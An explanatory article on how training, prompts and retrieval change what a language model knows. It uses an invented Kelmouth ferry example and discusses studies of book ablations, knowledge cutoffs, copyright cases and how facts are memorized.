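# How Books and Recent Texts Change What an AI System Knows and Does

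## Three ways an AI system takes in text

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on these models. New text can reach a model in three ways. Its developer can train it on the text, a user can put the text in the prompt, or a search program can search a collection and pass the model only the passages that match a question. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial by Claude's developer, Anthropic, identifies the same three sources for a model's answers.

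The effect of giving an AI system a thousand recent books depends mostly on how it takes them in. Training changes the model itself, for everyone who uses it afterwards, while a prompt or a search changes only the material the model works from in one conversation. Size matters too, because a thousand books are a tiny addition to a model's training data but far more than a prompt can hold.

### Tokens, weights and prediction

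Models process text in tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. A token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word, by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, but the ratio varies by model. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 Gemini tokens at 60 to 80 English words. According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview*, a million tokens came to about 750,000 words in Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 555,000 in Claude Opus 4.7, which has a newer tokenizer (the component that splits the text). The same book takes up about a third more tokens in Opus 4.7.

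What a model has learned lies in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has many billions of them. Together they fix a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far, and training tries to make those probabilities fit real text. The measure of misfit is the next-token loss:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to N

To calculate the loss on a text of N tokens, we take the logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to each token that came next, average these logarithms, and put a minus sign in front. The minus sign makes the result positive, so a lower loss means better prediction.

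Suppose one of the thousand books is a local history that contains the sentence "The last ferry left Kelmouth on 9 July 2026." (The town and the ferry are invented.) When predicting the month, a model with no information about the event can do little better than spread its probability over all twelve. If it gives "July" a probability of one-twelfth, that token adds about 2.5 to the sum, using natural logarithms. If the model later gives "July" a probability of 0.9, the token adds about 0.1.

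Training gets from the first figure towards the second in small steps. For each weight w, the training program works out how the loss would respond to a slight change in w, and then moves w a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. A single step usually averages over a great many texts, so a nine-word sentence about a ferry has only a slight influence on it. The step makes "July" slightly more probable in that context, but it doesn't store the sentence in the weights the way a disk stores a file. It also shifts the probabilities of other sentences, because they all depend on the same weights. Whether the model can later state the date depends a good deal on how often, and in how many wordings, the training texts repeat it.

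### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and a book can enter at any of them. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast corpus of web pages, code, books and other text. Continued pretraining applies the same procedure to an already trained model with additional text, and is the obvious way to add books that appeared too late for pretraining. Fine-tuning is shorter and uses a smaller, chosen set of texts, where the ferry sentence might appear as a question and answer instead of a line of history.

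According to Anthropic, a fine-tuned model starts "representing and mimicking the patterns and characteristics" of the new data, which include tone and format as well as content. Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning, where the training program raises or lowers the probability of whole answers according to a score.

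Every stage changes the model's weights. The change affects everyone who uses that version of the model, and it lasts beyond the session, until someone trains the model again. It is also hard to undo, because traces of the ferry sentence are spread across many weights rather than stored in one.

### Text in the prompt

Pasting the ferry sentence into a prompt has a quicker effect than training and leaves the weights unchanged. In the loss formula, training changes p itself, whereas a prompt changes only the earlier tokens to the right of the bar, on which the prediction depends. When those tokens include the ferry sentence, a question about the last ferry makes "July" very probable.

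The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once, limits this route. Anthropic compares it to a working memory, separate from the corpus the model trained on. The model's own output counts towards the limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, leaving 128,000 for the reply.

Developers use the prompt in the same way to tell a finished model about later events. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) published a passage from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5, the standing text that Anthropic places before a user's first message. According to the passage, Anthropic suspended access to two other Claude models on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. These events happened after Claude Opus 5's training data ended, and in the words of the passage, Claude "knows about them only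 from this notice". Without the notice, Claude Opus 5 would have to search for the news to learn of it.

When the session ends, nothing of the prompt remains in the model. Within a conversation, an assistant can refer back to something from an hour earlier because, as Anthropic explains, each turn sends the whole conversation to the model again. When the conversation nears the limit of the window, the application can ask the model for a summary and replace the full text with it, at the risk of dropping details. Anthropic calls this compaction. Some products also have the model write notes, which the software inserts at the start of later conversations. A note about the ferry might last for months, but it would still be text in one user's prompts, and deleting the note would remove the information completely.

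### Text fetched by search

Retrieval searches the books before any of their text enters the context window. In a common design, software first cuts the books into passages of perhaps a few hundred words and builds an index of them. The index may record the words in each passage, or a list of numbers calculated so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question comes in, the software compares it with the index, picks the handful of passages that match best, and puts them in the prompt. The model then processes them like any other prompt text. It gets the ferry sentence with a paragraph or so around it, but not the rest of the book.

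In newer systems, the model often decides whether to search. Anthropic says that Claude decides this on every turn, and that a higher effort setting makes it more likely to search and check before it answers.

After the session, the fetched passage is no longer in the context window and the weights are unchanged, but the collection is still available for the next question. Its owner can correct or withdraw a book, and the next search will reflect the change. The weak point is the search. The books do not help if the index returns the wrong passages or the model does not search at all. Questions are harder still when the answer is spread across many passages.

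### The knowledge cutoff

How much this matters depends on what the model has already learned in training. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, so the model would need a prompt or a search to learn that a ferry stopped running in July.

A single cutoff date is a simplification, though. Anthropic has distinguished between a training data cutoff, when the data ends, and a reliable knowledge cutoff, the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the training data cutoff was January 2026 and the reliable knowledge cutoff was August 2025. We would expect such a gap because people keep writing about an event for years, so a corpus holds few texts about its own last months. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives only one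 date per model, which is the reliable knowledge cutoff for Sonnet 4.6 but the training data cutoff for Claude Haiku 4.5.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's training cutoff from its answers to questions about the news. The researchers had a language model write about 8,400 candidate questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, then selected by hand 1,713 whose answers nobody could have known beforehand. The same language model graded the tested models' answers from 0 to 2, and the researchers looked for dates at which the average score fell sharply. For xAI's Grok 4, the score fell in late 2024, in line with the declared cutoff of November 2024. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, it fell in September 2023, ten months before the declared cutoff. Both models gave the wrong cutoff when asked. Grok 4's date was a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B named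 September 2021.

Claude Sonnet 4's average dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that initial pretraining ended in early 2023 and a more selective update followed. That is plausible but not certain, because the model also declined to answer nearly half the questions from the middle period, and it may have declined some that it could have answered. This matters when choosing books, because a title from the year before a model's official cutoff may be almost as new to the model as one from the year after.

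### A library of 1,000 books

One example will serve throughout: a library of 1,000 books, all published after a model's training ended. Let each have 90,000 words, a typical length for a novel or a work of general non-fiction. At three-quarters of a word per token, a book comes to 120,000 tokens and the library to 120 million. (With Anthropic's newer tokenizer it would be about 162 million.)

Developers rarely publish the size of their training corpora, but 15 trillion tokens is a reasonable round figure. The library would make up one in every 125,000 of those tokens. If it were mixed evenly into pretraining, it would take up a similarly small share of the steps.

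The same library is far larger than a context window. A window of one million tokens holds about eight of the books, so the whole collection would need 120 such windows. The leading models now have windows of about this size. Anthropic's *Models overview* currently lists one million tokens for all four of the latest Claude models, GPT-6 Astra has slightly more, and Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026) reports one million for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

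Context windows grew quickly, then stopped growing for a while. Willison quotes Steven Johnson, who worked on Google's reading tool NotebookLM, as recalling that the window held about 1,500 words in the summer of 2022. By February 2024 Google was offering a preview of a million-token window, and most large developers have since settled near that size. One exception is Meta's Llama 4 Scout, announced in April 2025 with a window of ten million tokens, enough for about 83 of the books.

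In December 2026, *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory* (Riley, 2026) reported on a model that can draw on a much larger amount of text, 120 million tokens, which is exactly the size of the library. The model keeps the text in a built-in memory and pulls out what seems relevant instead of attending to all of it at every step, so the design lies somewhere between a long prompt and retrieval. In the company's tests, 0GM-2.0 beat Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, which used ordinary retrieval, on seven of ten long-memory benchmarks. It trailed them on the other three, two of which favour knowledge memorized in training, so its large memory did not make up for what was missing from its weights.

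The routes also differ in cost. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and double that when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. Running the whole library through the model once, two books at a time to stay under that threshold, would take 500 prompts and cost about $1,200, not counting the replies. Running it seven books at a time would cost about $2,400. Either way, the model would retain nothing afterwards. A search that fetched ten passages of 500 tokens each would add five cents to the cost of a question.

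### Four things that can change

"Learning" a book can mean several things, which experiments measure separately. The simplest is recalling facts, such as the date the last ferry left Kelmouth.

Using a fact is harder than reciting it. If someone planning a trip for September 2026 asks for the best way across the bay without mentioning the ferry's history, a model that can recite the date may still recommend the ferry. Pęzik and colleagues found a related failure when they asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, after the model's probable cutoff. The model applied older, less protective American thresholds and expressed no doubt. A direct question about the new rule might have exposed the gap that went unnoticed in the answer to the practical one.

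A model's style can change without its knowledge changing. A model fine-tuned on the local history might pick up its long sentences and frequent references to tide tables without being able to state one date from it. A text can also change a model's opinions and conduct. If the book argues that closing the ferry was a disgrace, a model might come to say so when asked, or might start steering people towards the remaining boats when it books travel as an agent. The notice to Claude Opus 5 is meant to affect both recall and conduct. It contains the dates of the suspension, along with instructions to confirm them matter-of-factly and keep personal opinions on export controls out of the answer.

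## What books add to a model's training

Books are a small part of the text used to train large language models, but developers have gone to considerable trouble to get them. In 2022 and early 2023 Meta, the developer of the Llama models, tried to license books from several major publishers, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. When the talks stalled, the company used pirated copies. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) describes these events. The court issued the order in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit that thirteen authors brought over the training of Llama. Meta won on the training claim. The ruling is also useful for its account of what the company's staff and experts said about books, most of which neither side disputed.

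### Why developers want books

One of Meta's expert witnesses described books as "long but consistent". A book keeps one style and structure over tens of thousands of words, and the court accepted that such text helps a model work with more text at once. The loss formula may explain this. On a short web page, the few sentences before a token contain nearly everything that helps to predict it. In chapter 20 of a novel, the name of the man at the door may depend on a letter in chapter 3. A model that can use the letter gets a lower loss, so training adjusts the weights toward using it.

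This works only if chapter 3 is in the same training sequence as the text being predicted. Developers cut long texts into sequences, and the model can use only earlier tokens in the same sequence to make a prediction. With sequences of 4,096 tokens, a book of 120,000 tokens becomes about 30 pieces, and the model can't use the letter in its prediction.

The court also noted that books are generally well written and grammatical, while text from the internet varies widely. Books are also useful for a reason the court did not give, which is that some cover subjects the web barely mentions. A local history, for example, may be the only detailed account of the Kelmouth ferry. One study provides some indirect evidence for this. In it, having a book in a pirated collection improved models' recall of names from that book, and the improvement was greatest for obscure books. Matthew Sag's *Piracy, Proxies,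 and Performance* criticises the study on other grounds.

Meta's staff were enthusiastic about books, which one employee called the "best resources we can think of". In October 2022, the company downloaded LibGen, an online library of pirated books and articles, to measure whether training on it would improve Llama.

### How an ablation works

The usual way to find out is an ablation. Researchers train one model on a corpus that includes the books and another on a corpus that lacks them. They keep everything else the same, including the size of the model, the number of training steps and the learning rate, and then give both models the same tests. The estimated effect of the books is the difference:

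effect = score with books − score without books

The result depends on what replaces the books. If both models train on the same number of tokens, the one without books has to train on something else, perhaps more web pages or a second pass over the same ones, so the ablation compares books with that substitute. If the researchers add books without removing anything else, the model with books trains on more tokens, and some of its gain may come from the extra training.

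Chance also affects a model's scores. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the texts in random order, so two runs on the same corpus end with slightly different scores. Repeating each run several times would show how large these differences are, but large models cost so much to train that researchers often run each version only once.

### The Norwegian experiment

The most thorough public comparison of models trained with and without books comes from Norway. Rights holders' organisations had asked the government for compensation if developers used their members' work, and the culture ministry asked the National Library for evidence. The library, which has digitised almost every book in Norwegian, worked with two universities to train 17 models, each with 7 billion parameters. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues,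 2024) describes them.

The researchers built a base corpus of 40 billion words from web pages, Wikipedia, code, government reports and out-of-copyright books. An extended corpus of 82 billion words added books and newspapers that publishers control. They trained one model from scratch on each corpus for 64,000 steps. They then trained the base model for another 10,000 steps on each of nine subsets of the publishers' material. The tests covered 28 tasks, including reading comprehension, translation, grammar and general knowledge. The table gives the average change from the base model's scores for the five subsets the paper discusses in detail.

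| Text added to the base model | Words (billions) | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction books | 5.3 | −1.40% |
| Non-fiction books | 12.4 | +3.22% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.37% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.52% |
| Books originally in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | +5.51% |

The model trained on the extended corpus from the start did best, scoring 6.73% above the base model. Copyrighted books and newspapers supplied only about 26 billion of the 42 billion extra words, so they may not account for the whole gain. Much of the rest was probably text in other languages, which the researchers had to add to keep the proportions between languages constant.

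The models trained on the subsets each had 10,000 more training steps than the base model, but there was no comparison model trained for the same extra steps on more of the base corpus. Part of the 3.22% gain for non-fiction may therefore come from extra training of any kind. This does not apply to fiction, where the score fell despite the extra steps.

When De la Rosa and colleagues started from the weights of Mistral 7B, a stronger model trained mainly on English, the difference between the base and extended versions nearly disappeared. They suggest that the quantity of training may matter more than its quality, with diminishing returns to more text, or that Mistral's undisclosed training data may already have included similar material. Either would reduce the benefit that today's developers could expect from adding more books. Fine-tuning on nearly 5,000 example instructions also narrowed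 the gap between the two versions.

### Meta's tests and the puzzle of fiction

Meta's internal experiments had a different result for fiction. Its researchers replaced part of Llama's training data with books from LibGen and retrained the model, according to dev.ua's *Court documents reveal Meta's secret experiments in AI training*, which summarises Business Insider's reporting on a document from the *Kadrey* case. The score on BoolQ, a set of 15,942 yes/no questions, rose by 4.5% with science, technology and fiction books, and by 6% with fiction alone. The document also records a gain of 5.5% on SIQA, a test of common sense about social situations.

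Meta's results do not establish that fiction is better than science for answering questions. Developers usually score BoolQ on a public portion of 3,270 questions. If a model gets 70% of them right, the standard error from the choice of questions is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 3,270), or 0.8 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such models is about 1.1 points. If Meta's figures are percentage points, the gap of 1.5 between the two mixtures could easily be chance, though a rise of 4.5 or 6 is harder to attribute to chance. The article does not give the model's size or the number of runs, or make clear whether the gains are percentage points or proportions of the earlier score.

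Still, fiction appears to help in the English experiment and hurt in the Norwegian one. Language is the most obvious difference between them, but it doesn't seem to explain the results on its own. Norwegian text is scarce, so we might expect novels to help a Norwegian model more than an English one, but only if the novels resemble the tests. Dialogue, dialect or older spelling could make them a poor match.

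The benchmarks differ too. Novels are full of people reacting to each other, so they could plausibly help with SIQA. Several of the Norwegian tasks are closer to journalism, such as judging whether a professional review is favourable or answering quiz questions from the public broadcaster NRK. The Norwegian model with added fiction did produce the most varied text. The researchers called for new tests of creative writing and the understanding of plots, which count for little in an average over 28 mostly practical tasks.

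The books also displaced different things in the Meta and Norwegian experiments. In Meta's tests, they replaced other training data, so the gain partly reflects how useful that data was. If it was poor web text, almost any competent prose might have improved on it. In Norway, the fiction came after the base model had finished its main training, and 10,000 steps of novels may have shifted the model away from the kinds of writing in the tests.

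The collections also differed in size. The Norwegian fiction collection was less than half as large as the non-fiction one, but both runs had the same number of steps. If the steps were equally large, the model went through the novels more than twice as often as it would have gone through the non-fiction, and a model learns less from each repetition. Finally, the researchers trained each version only once, so a fall of 1.4% may be partly noise.

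We guess that the benchmarks and the timing explain most of the conflict, but neither experiment separates these explanations. A fair test would add the same amount of fiction in both languages, at the same stage of training, in place of the same material. It would also include tasks at which we might expect readers of fiction to do well.

### Different texts, different strengths

A later experiment gives some support to the explanation from benchmarks. Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026), in *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, trained small models on two corpora. One was the 1911 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, whose articles average about 1,100 words. The other was the BabyLM 2026 corpus, a mixture of speech to children, dialogue, simple Wikipedia articles and transcripts. Its documents average fewer than nine words. The researchers used 10 million words from each corpus in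 the first round and 37 million from each in the second, with the same training procedure for both corpora.

For each corpus, they trained "teacher" models of 360 to 705 million parameters and "student" models of 58 million. Some students learned only from the text, while others also learned to match the teachers' probabilities for each next token, a technique called distillation. Across all model types, both corpus sizes and two random seeds, this gave 20 matched comparisons between *Britannica* and BabyLM.

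BLiMP tests grammar by checking whether a model gives a higher probability to the correct sentence in each pair. The BabyLM models won all 20 comparisons on this test, while the *Britannica* models won 18 on Entity Tracking, which describes objects moving in and out of boxes and tests whether a model can identify the final contents. Among distilled students trained on 10 million words, BabyLM led by about 8 points on grammar and *Britannica* led by about 20 on tracking. With 37 million words, the gap in grammar grew to more than 10 points and the gap in tracking shrank to 5.

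So a researcher who used only the grammar test would conclude that BabyLM was the better corpus, while one who used only the tracking test would usually conclude the opposite. The encyclopedia also didn't seem to give its models more general knowledge. Both groups scored around 50% on a test of basic facts about the world, roughly what guessing would achieve.

BabyLM's many short documents produced 37% more tokens from the same number of words, so the researchers also ran a version with equal numbers of training steps. The pattern held in three of the four model types they tested. In the fourth, a student model trained without distillation, training on BabyLM gave a tracking score 1.3 points higher. Tracking scores varied widely between random seeds, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

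The models trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, about 90 words of *Britannica*, so they never processed a whole article of average length. The length of the encyclopedia's articles is therefore unlikely to explain its success. If coherence helped, it did so within a paragraph. Vaira and colleagues suggest that the steady topic and frequent third-person references of encyclopedia prose resemble the tracking test, though they have no detailed account of how this works. Two corpora are too few to identify the cause, and an effect in models trained on 37 million words may not persist in one trained on trillions.

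### Taking the books away

Removing books from the training of models with long context windows should give better evidence on length. Books3, a large collection of pirated books, was part of several public corpora until copyright complaints led hosts to take it down. Researchers who repeated earlier work had to do without it, which created an accidental ablation.

Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Stacked from One*, compare results from before and after in terms of perplexity, a measure that comes directly from the next-token loss L:

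perplexity = e^L

A perplexity of 6 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The comparison covers two methods of extending the context window of the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, each with and without Books3 in the additional training. The test texts include old books from Project Gutenberg.

Both YaRN and CEPE did worse on the Gutenberg books at 32,000 tokens when trained without Books3. Perplexity was 13% higher (7.14 versus 6.32) for YaRN, a method that adjusts how the model represents each token's position. It was 2% higher (6.80 versus 6.66) for CEPE, which uses a second, smaller model to process the earlier text.

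The gap between models trained with and without books hardly widens as the test passages get longer, as it should if the special value of books lay in their length. At 4,000 tokens YaRN was already 11% worse without Books3, and CEPE stayed between 1% and about 3% worse from 4,000 tokens to 128,000. CEPE's perplexity on scientific papers was also higher, by 6% at 4,000 tokens and 7% at 32,000. Han and colleagues attribute the loss to the absence of well-structured, expert writing, which fits a loss at every length better than a lack of long-range coherence does.

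However, a slightly worse reproduction could also explain CEPE's results without Books3. Those figures come from the researchers' own reproduction of the method, and one that was worse overall would do worse at every length and on every kind of text. The YaRN figures are uncertain too, since the paper's main results give a perplexity of 6.91, not 7.14, for YaRN on the same test without Books3. Using the lower figure would cut the apparent benefit of the books by more than a quarter. The evidence favours including books, but it is weaker than evidence from a planned ablation would be.

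### When other texts can fill the gap

Removing good text does not always make a model worse. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) studied web pages whose owners ask AI developers not to collect them. They define the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between a model trained on everything and one trained only on pages without such a request. As of January 2025, the requests they checked covered 8% of the tokens in their corpus and came disproportionately from news, science and medical sites.

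The researchers trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The model trained on all the pages averaged 42.5 over ten general benchmarks, and the compliant model averaged 42.8. When they removed a further 1,158 news publishers, the average was still 42.6. News articles get reprinted, quoted and summarised, so much of the publishers' content remained in the corpus at other web addresses.

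Restricted medical pages, by contrast, were followed by higher scores in the longer of two training runs. The researchers took a compliant model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion. When these included the restricted medical pages, the model scored 63.0 instead of 61.4 on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research, and 46.9 instead of 44.5 on a set of questions about public health and science. The result is tentative, because a much shorter run showed no gain on PubMedQA and a gain of less than a point on the other test. It fits the idea that text is most valuable when no other text contains the same information.

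The experiment also suggests that a single benchmark can be noisy. On WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, the compliant model beat the one with more data by 5.3 points, close to the size of the gains in Meta's tests. The restricted pages are very unlikely to have made the model that much worse at pronouns. Chance is a likelier cause, because the model is small and scored near the 50% that guessing would give.

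These results concern web pages, so we can't assume they apply to books. A model may learn some of what is in a bestseller from reviews, summaries and quotations online, even without training on the book itself. The Kelmouth history would probably have almost no such coverage.

### One book and all books

In the *Kadrey* case, the authors suing Meta argued that the company's eagerness for books was a sign of their value. Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) describes the effect of any single book on a model's performance as an "infinitesimally small and negligible contribution". According to a *Vanity Fair* report discussed by the computer scientist Nick Vincent, one of Meta's expert witnesses said that a single book changed performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, which the expert called "no different from noise".

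Both sides can be right, because they are measuring different things. Let S be a model's score on some benchmark. Then:

value of book i = S(all books) − S(all books except i)

value of books as a class = S(all books) − S(no books)

The sum of the first quantity over every book does not generally equal the second. Suppose two books record the date of the last Kelmouth ferry, and either is enough for the model to learn it. Removing just one of them changes nothing, so the first formula gives each book a value of zero, even though the model would not learn the date if both were removed.

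The Norwegian results show something similar at a larger scale. Non-fiction added 3.22% and newspapers 6.37%, but the two together added only 6.52%. Judged by what it contributed once the newspapers were there, the non-fiction was worth just 0.15%. (The combined run had no extra steps, so the two kinds of text also competed for the same training time.)

One way to divide the credit more evenly is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, which averages what each book adds over every order in which the books could arrive. In the ferry example, whichever book comes first supplies the date, so each gets half the credit. Computing the Shapley value exactly would require training a model on every possible subset of the books, which is infeasible for a large collection.

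Vincent points out that the choice of group also depends on how authors would bargain. Valuing books one at a time assumes that each author would bargain alone. If authors or publishers could act together, the estimate should measure the loss of their whole catalogue. He recommends estimates for firms, groups of firms and economic sectors rather than single books.

The figure of 0.06% is an upper limit on an effect too small to distinguish from chance, and we can't multiply it by the number of books. For the library of 1,000 books, that would give an absurd gain of up to 60%. We can make a rough estimate from the Norwegian experiment instead. The library's 90 million words are about 0.7% of the non-fiction that raised the average score by 3.22%. A proportional share of that gain would be about 0.02%, far too little for any of the tests in this section to detect.

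Questions about the books themselves might be more sensitive than general benchmarks. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about events in particular *New York Times* articles. The model trained on the restricted pages answered 28.9% correctly and the compliant model 27.5%, even though the compliant model did slightly better on the general benchmarks. The 1.4-point difference is in the expected direction, but with 1,000 questions it is no larger than the standard error of a single score.

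## How the content of a text is stored in a model

A book can improve a model's general abilities without teaching it much of what the book says. After one pass over the Kelmouth history, a model probably still couldn't say when the last ferry left. The pass makes the right date only slightly more probable, and later training reverses part of that gain. What remains may help only when a prompt repeats the book's wording. Developers can overcome much of this problem by training on many rewritten versions of a text, and recent experiments suggest which kinds of rewriting work best.

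### What one exposure does

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed individual facts through training. They used partly trained versions of OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate weights. They resumed the training but replaced a little of the normal text with passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in identical words, 100 steps apart. Others appeared ten times in different words, and others appeared only once.

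After each step, the researchers measured the log probability that the model gave to the phrase completing each test sentence. Some test sentences came straight from the passages, some were paraphrases, and others required the model to combine several statements from a passage.

Each exposure raised the log probability within a few dozen steps, and then it began to fall. The rise was largest for copied sentences and smallest for those that combined statements. To describe the fall, Chang and colleagues calculated the share of the gain that the model still had after t further steps:

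R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before)

Here ℓ is the log probability of the phrase. The share fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time:

R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a · log(t₂ / t₁)

A larger *a* means faster forgetting. For copied sentences, *a* was 0.25 in the 7-billion-parameter model after identical repetitions and 0.21 after reworded ones. If the logarithm is base ten, which fits the gains remaining about 1,000 steps after the last exposure, a value of 0.25 means that the model loses a quarter of its gain between the 10th and 100th steps and another quarter by the 1,000th.

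The decay can occur even if no text contradicts the fact. The model uses the same weights for all sentences, so training on unrelated texts can happen to make "July" less probable again.

A second exposure starts from what remains of the first gain. If exposures come often enough, the gains build up until the right answer becomes the most probable. Chang and colleagues infer a learnability threshold, an interval between exposures beyond which each gain disappears before the next arrives. A model would never learn a fact that appeared less often than this, however long it trained. This may explain why models know famous facts well and obscure ones badly. Chang and colleagues warn that the threshold in a real corpus could differ from their estimates, partly because related facts may support each other.

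More pretraining did not make the model better at absorbing new facts. The gain per exposure was about the same after 1.5 trillion tokens as after 170 billion, although it was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in one with 1 billion. Prior knowledge of the subject may matter more. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that the best predictor of whether a model learns an updated fact about a person or place is how often that person or place appeared in its pretraining data. Models learned almost nothing lasting about rare ones, so they would probably retain little about Kelmouth.

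Repeating the same text many times is a poor remedy. The same study trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of documents 100 times. Recall of the facts peaked between the third and fifth passes and then collapsed. Perplexity on the documents fell and stayed low, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the collapse.

### Facts that depend on their wording

A model can also memorize a text perfectly and still fail to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave a person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. The researchers trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and then tested them on the same kinds of question about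 the other half.

With one biography per person, the models could predict the first token of nearly every fact when they had the preceding text. Yet they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Neither larger models nor more than 1,000 passes over the biographies solved the problem. Varying the text did:

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One version | 9.7% |
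| Five versions in different words, with facts in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, with sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five versions in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the numbers the model computes internally at various points in a biography. With only one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time just after the name, and close to 100% just before the employer appeared. The model had linked the employer to the details that came before it, such as the birth date and university, and hardly at all to the name alone. Such a model therefore has almost no way to retrieve the employer when a question contains only the name.

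With five varied biographies, the classifier could identify the employer almost perfectly from the name alone. When the order of the sentences varies, only the name reliably precedes every fact, so training strengthens the link between the name and each fact. If a text always appears in the same order, a model might recall the ferry's last day only after a prompt that repeats the preceding paragraph about the harbour's finances.

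The 9.7% figure probably exaggerates the difficulty for a large assistant, because these small models had trained only on biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave only some of the people varied biographies, accuracy also rose for the others. Ordinary pretraining contains many varied accounts of famous people, so it may teach a model to link facts to names in general. When they put the questions into pretraining instead of saving them for fine-tuning, accuracy reached 86.6% even with one biography per person.

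Translation is the most extreme change of wording. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) inserted invented facts into the training data of bilingual models, up to 1,000 times in each language. In a 360-million-parameter model trained on English and Arabic, an exposure to a fact in the other language was worth only 0.9% as much as an exposure in the language of the question. At 7 billion parameters, it was worth 5.9% as much.

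The researchers then trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in the numbers assigned to the tokens. Facts still did not transfer between the copies. This suggests that much of a model's apparent knowledge of facts consists of associations between particular tokens. It may also explain why French translations raised accuracy to about 40% in the biography experiment, since French shares an alphabet and many names with English.

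### Other words or other explanations

Biographies are an easy case because each fact stands alone, whereas a real book contains arguments and facts that depend on each other. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how best to rewrite more complicated material. They used 12 computer science papers, 12 American court opinions and 12 medical case reports, averaging about 5,900 tokens each. All 36 documents were published after the cutoff of the OLMo-2 models' training data.

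Lee and colleagues distinguish paraphrases from auxiliary views. A paraphrase rewords the text paragraph by paragraph. An auxiliary view explains the content in another form, and they used blog posts, textbook chapters, and questions with answers. For the ferry, a paraphrase might read "Kelmouth's final ferry departed on 9 July 2026", while a textbook chapter might use the closure to explain how small ports lose their transport links.

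The researchers continued the training of models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters for 100 steps, adding the test material to normal pretraining text at every step. They compared four sets of material, each with the same number of tokens:

- the source documents alone
- the sources and nine paraphrases of each
- the sources, paraphrases and auxiliary views
- auxiliary views alone

The researchers tested the model with two kinds of question. Factual questions covered statements in the documents, and inference questions required the model to work out something the documents did not state. Each kind had a multiple-choice format and a format in which the researchers measured the log probability of an exact phrase at the end of a sentence, where closer to zero is better. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model in the version of the experiment closest to ordinary pretraining.

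| Training material | Factual, multiple choice | Inference, multiple choice | Factual, log probability | Inference, log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.30 | −14.79 |
| Sources | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.00 | −12.85 |
| Sources and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.33 | −12.53 |
| Sources, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.56 | −10.82 |
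| Auxiliary views alone | 42.3% | 50.9% | −11.99 | −10.62 |

Paraphrases made almost no difference here, while adding auxiliary views improved every score. The improvement in factual recall is surprising, because the model was trained on the original sentences less often. Lee and colleagues conclude that a broader grasp of a subject makes its details easier to memorize. A simpler possible explanation is that the auxiliary views, like the shuffled biographies, put each fact in new contexts, so the model can retrieve it from more starting points.

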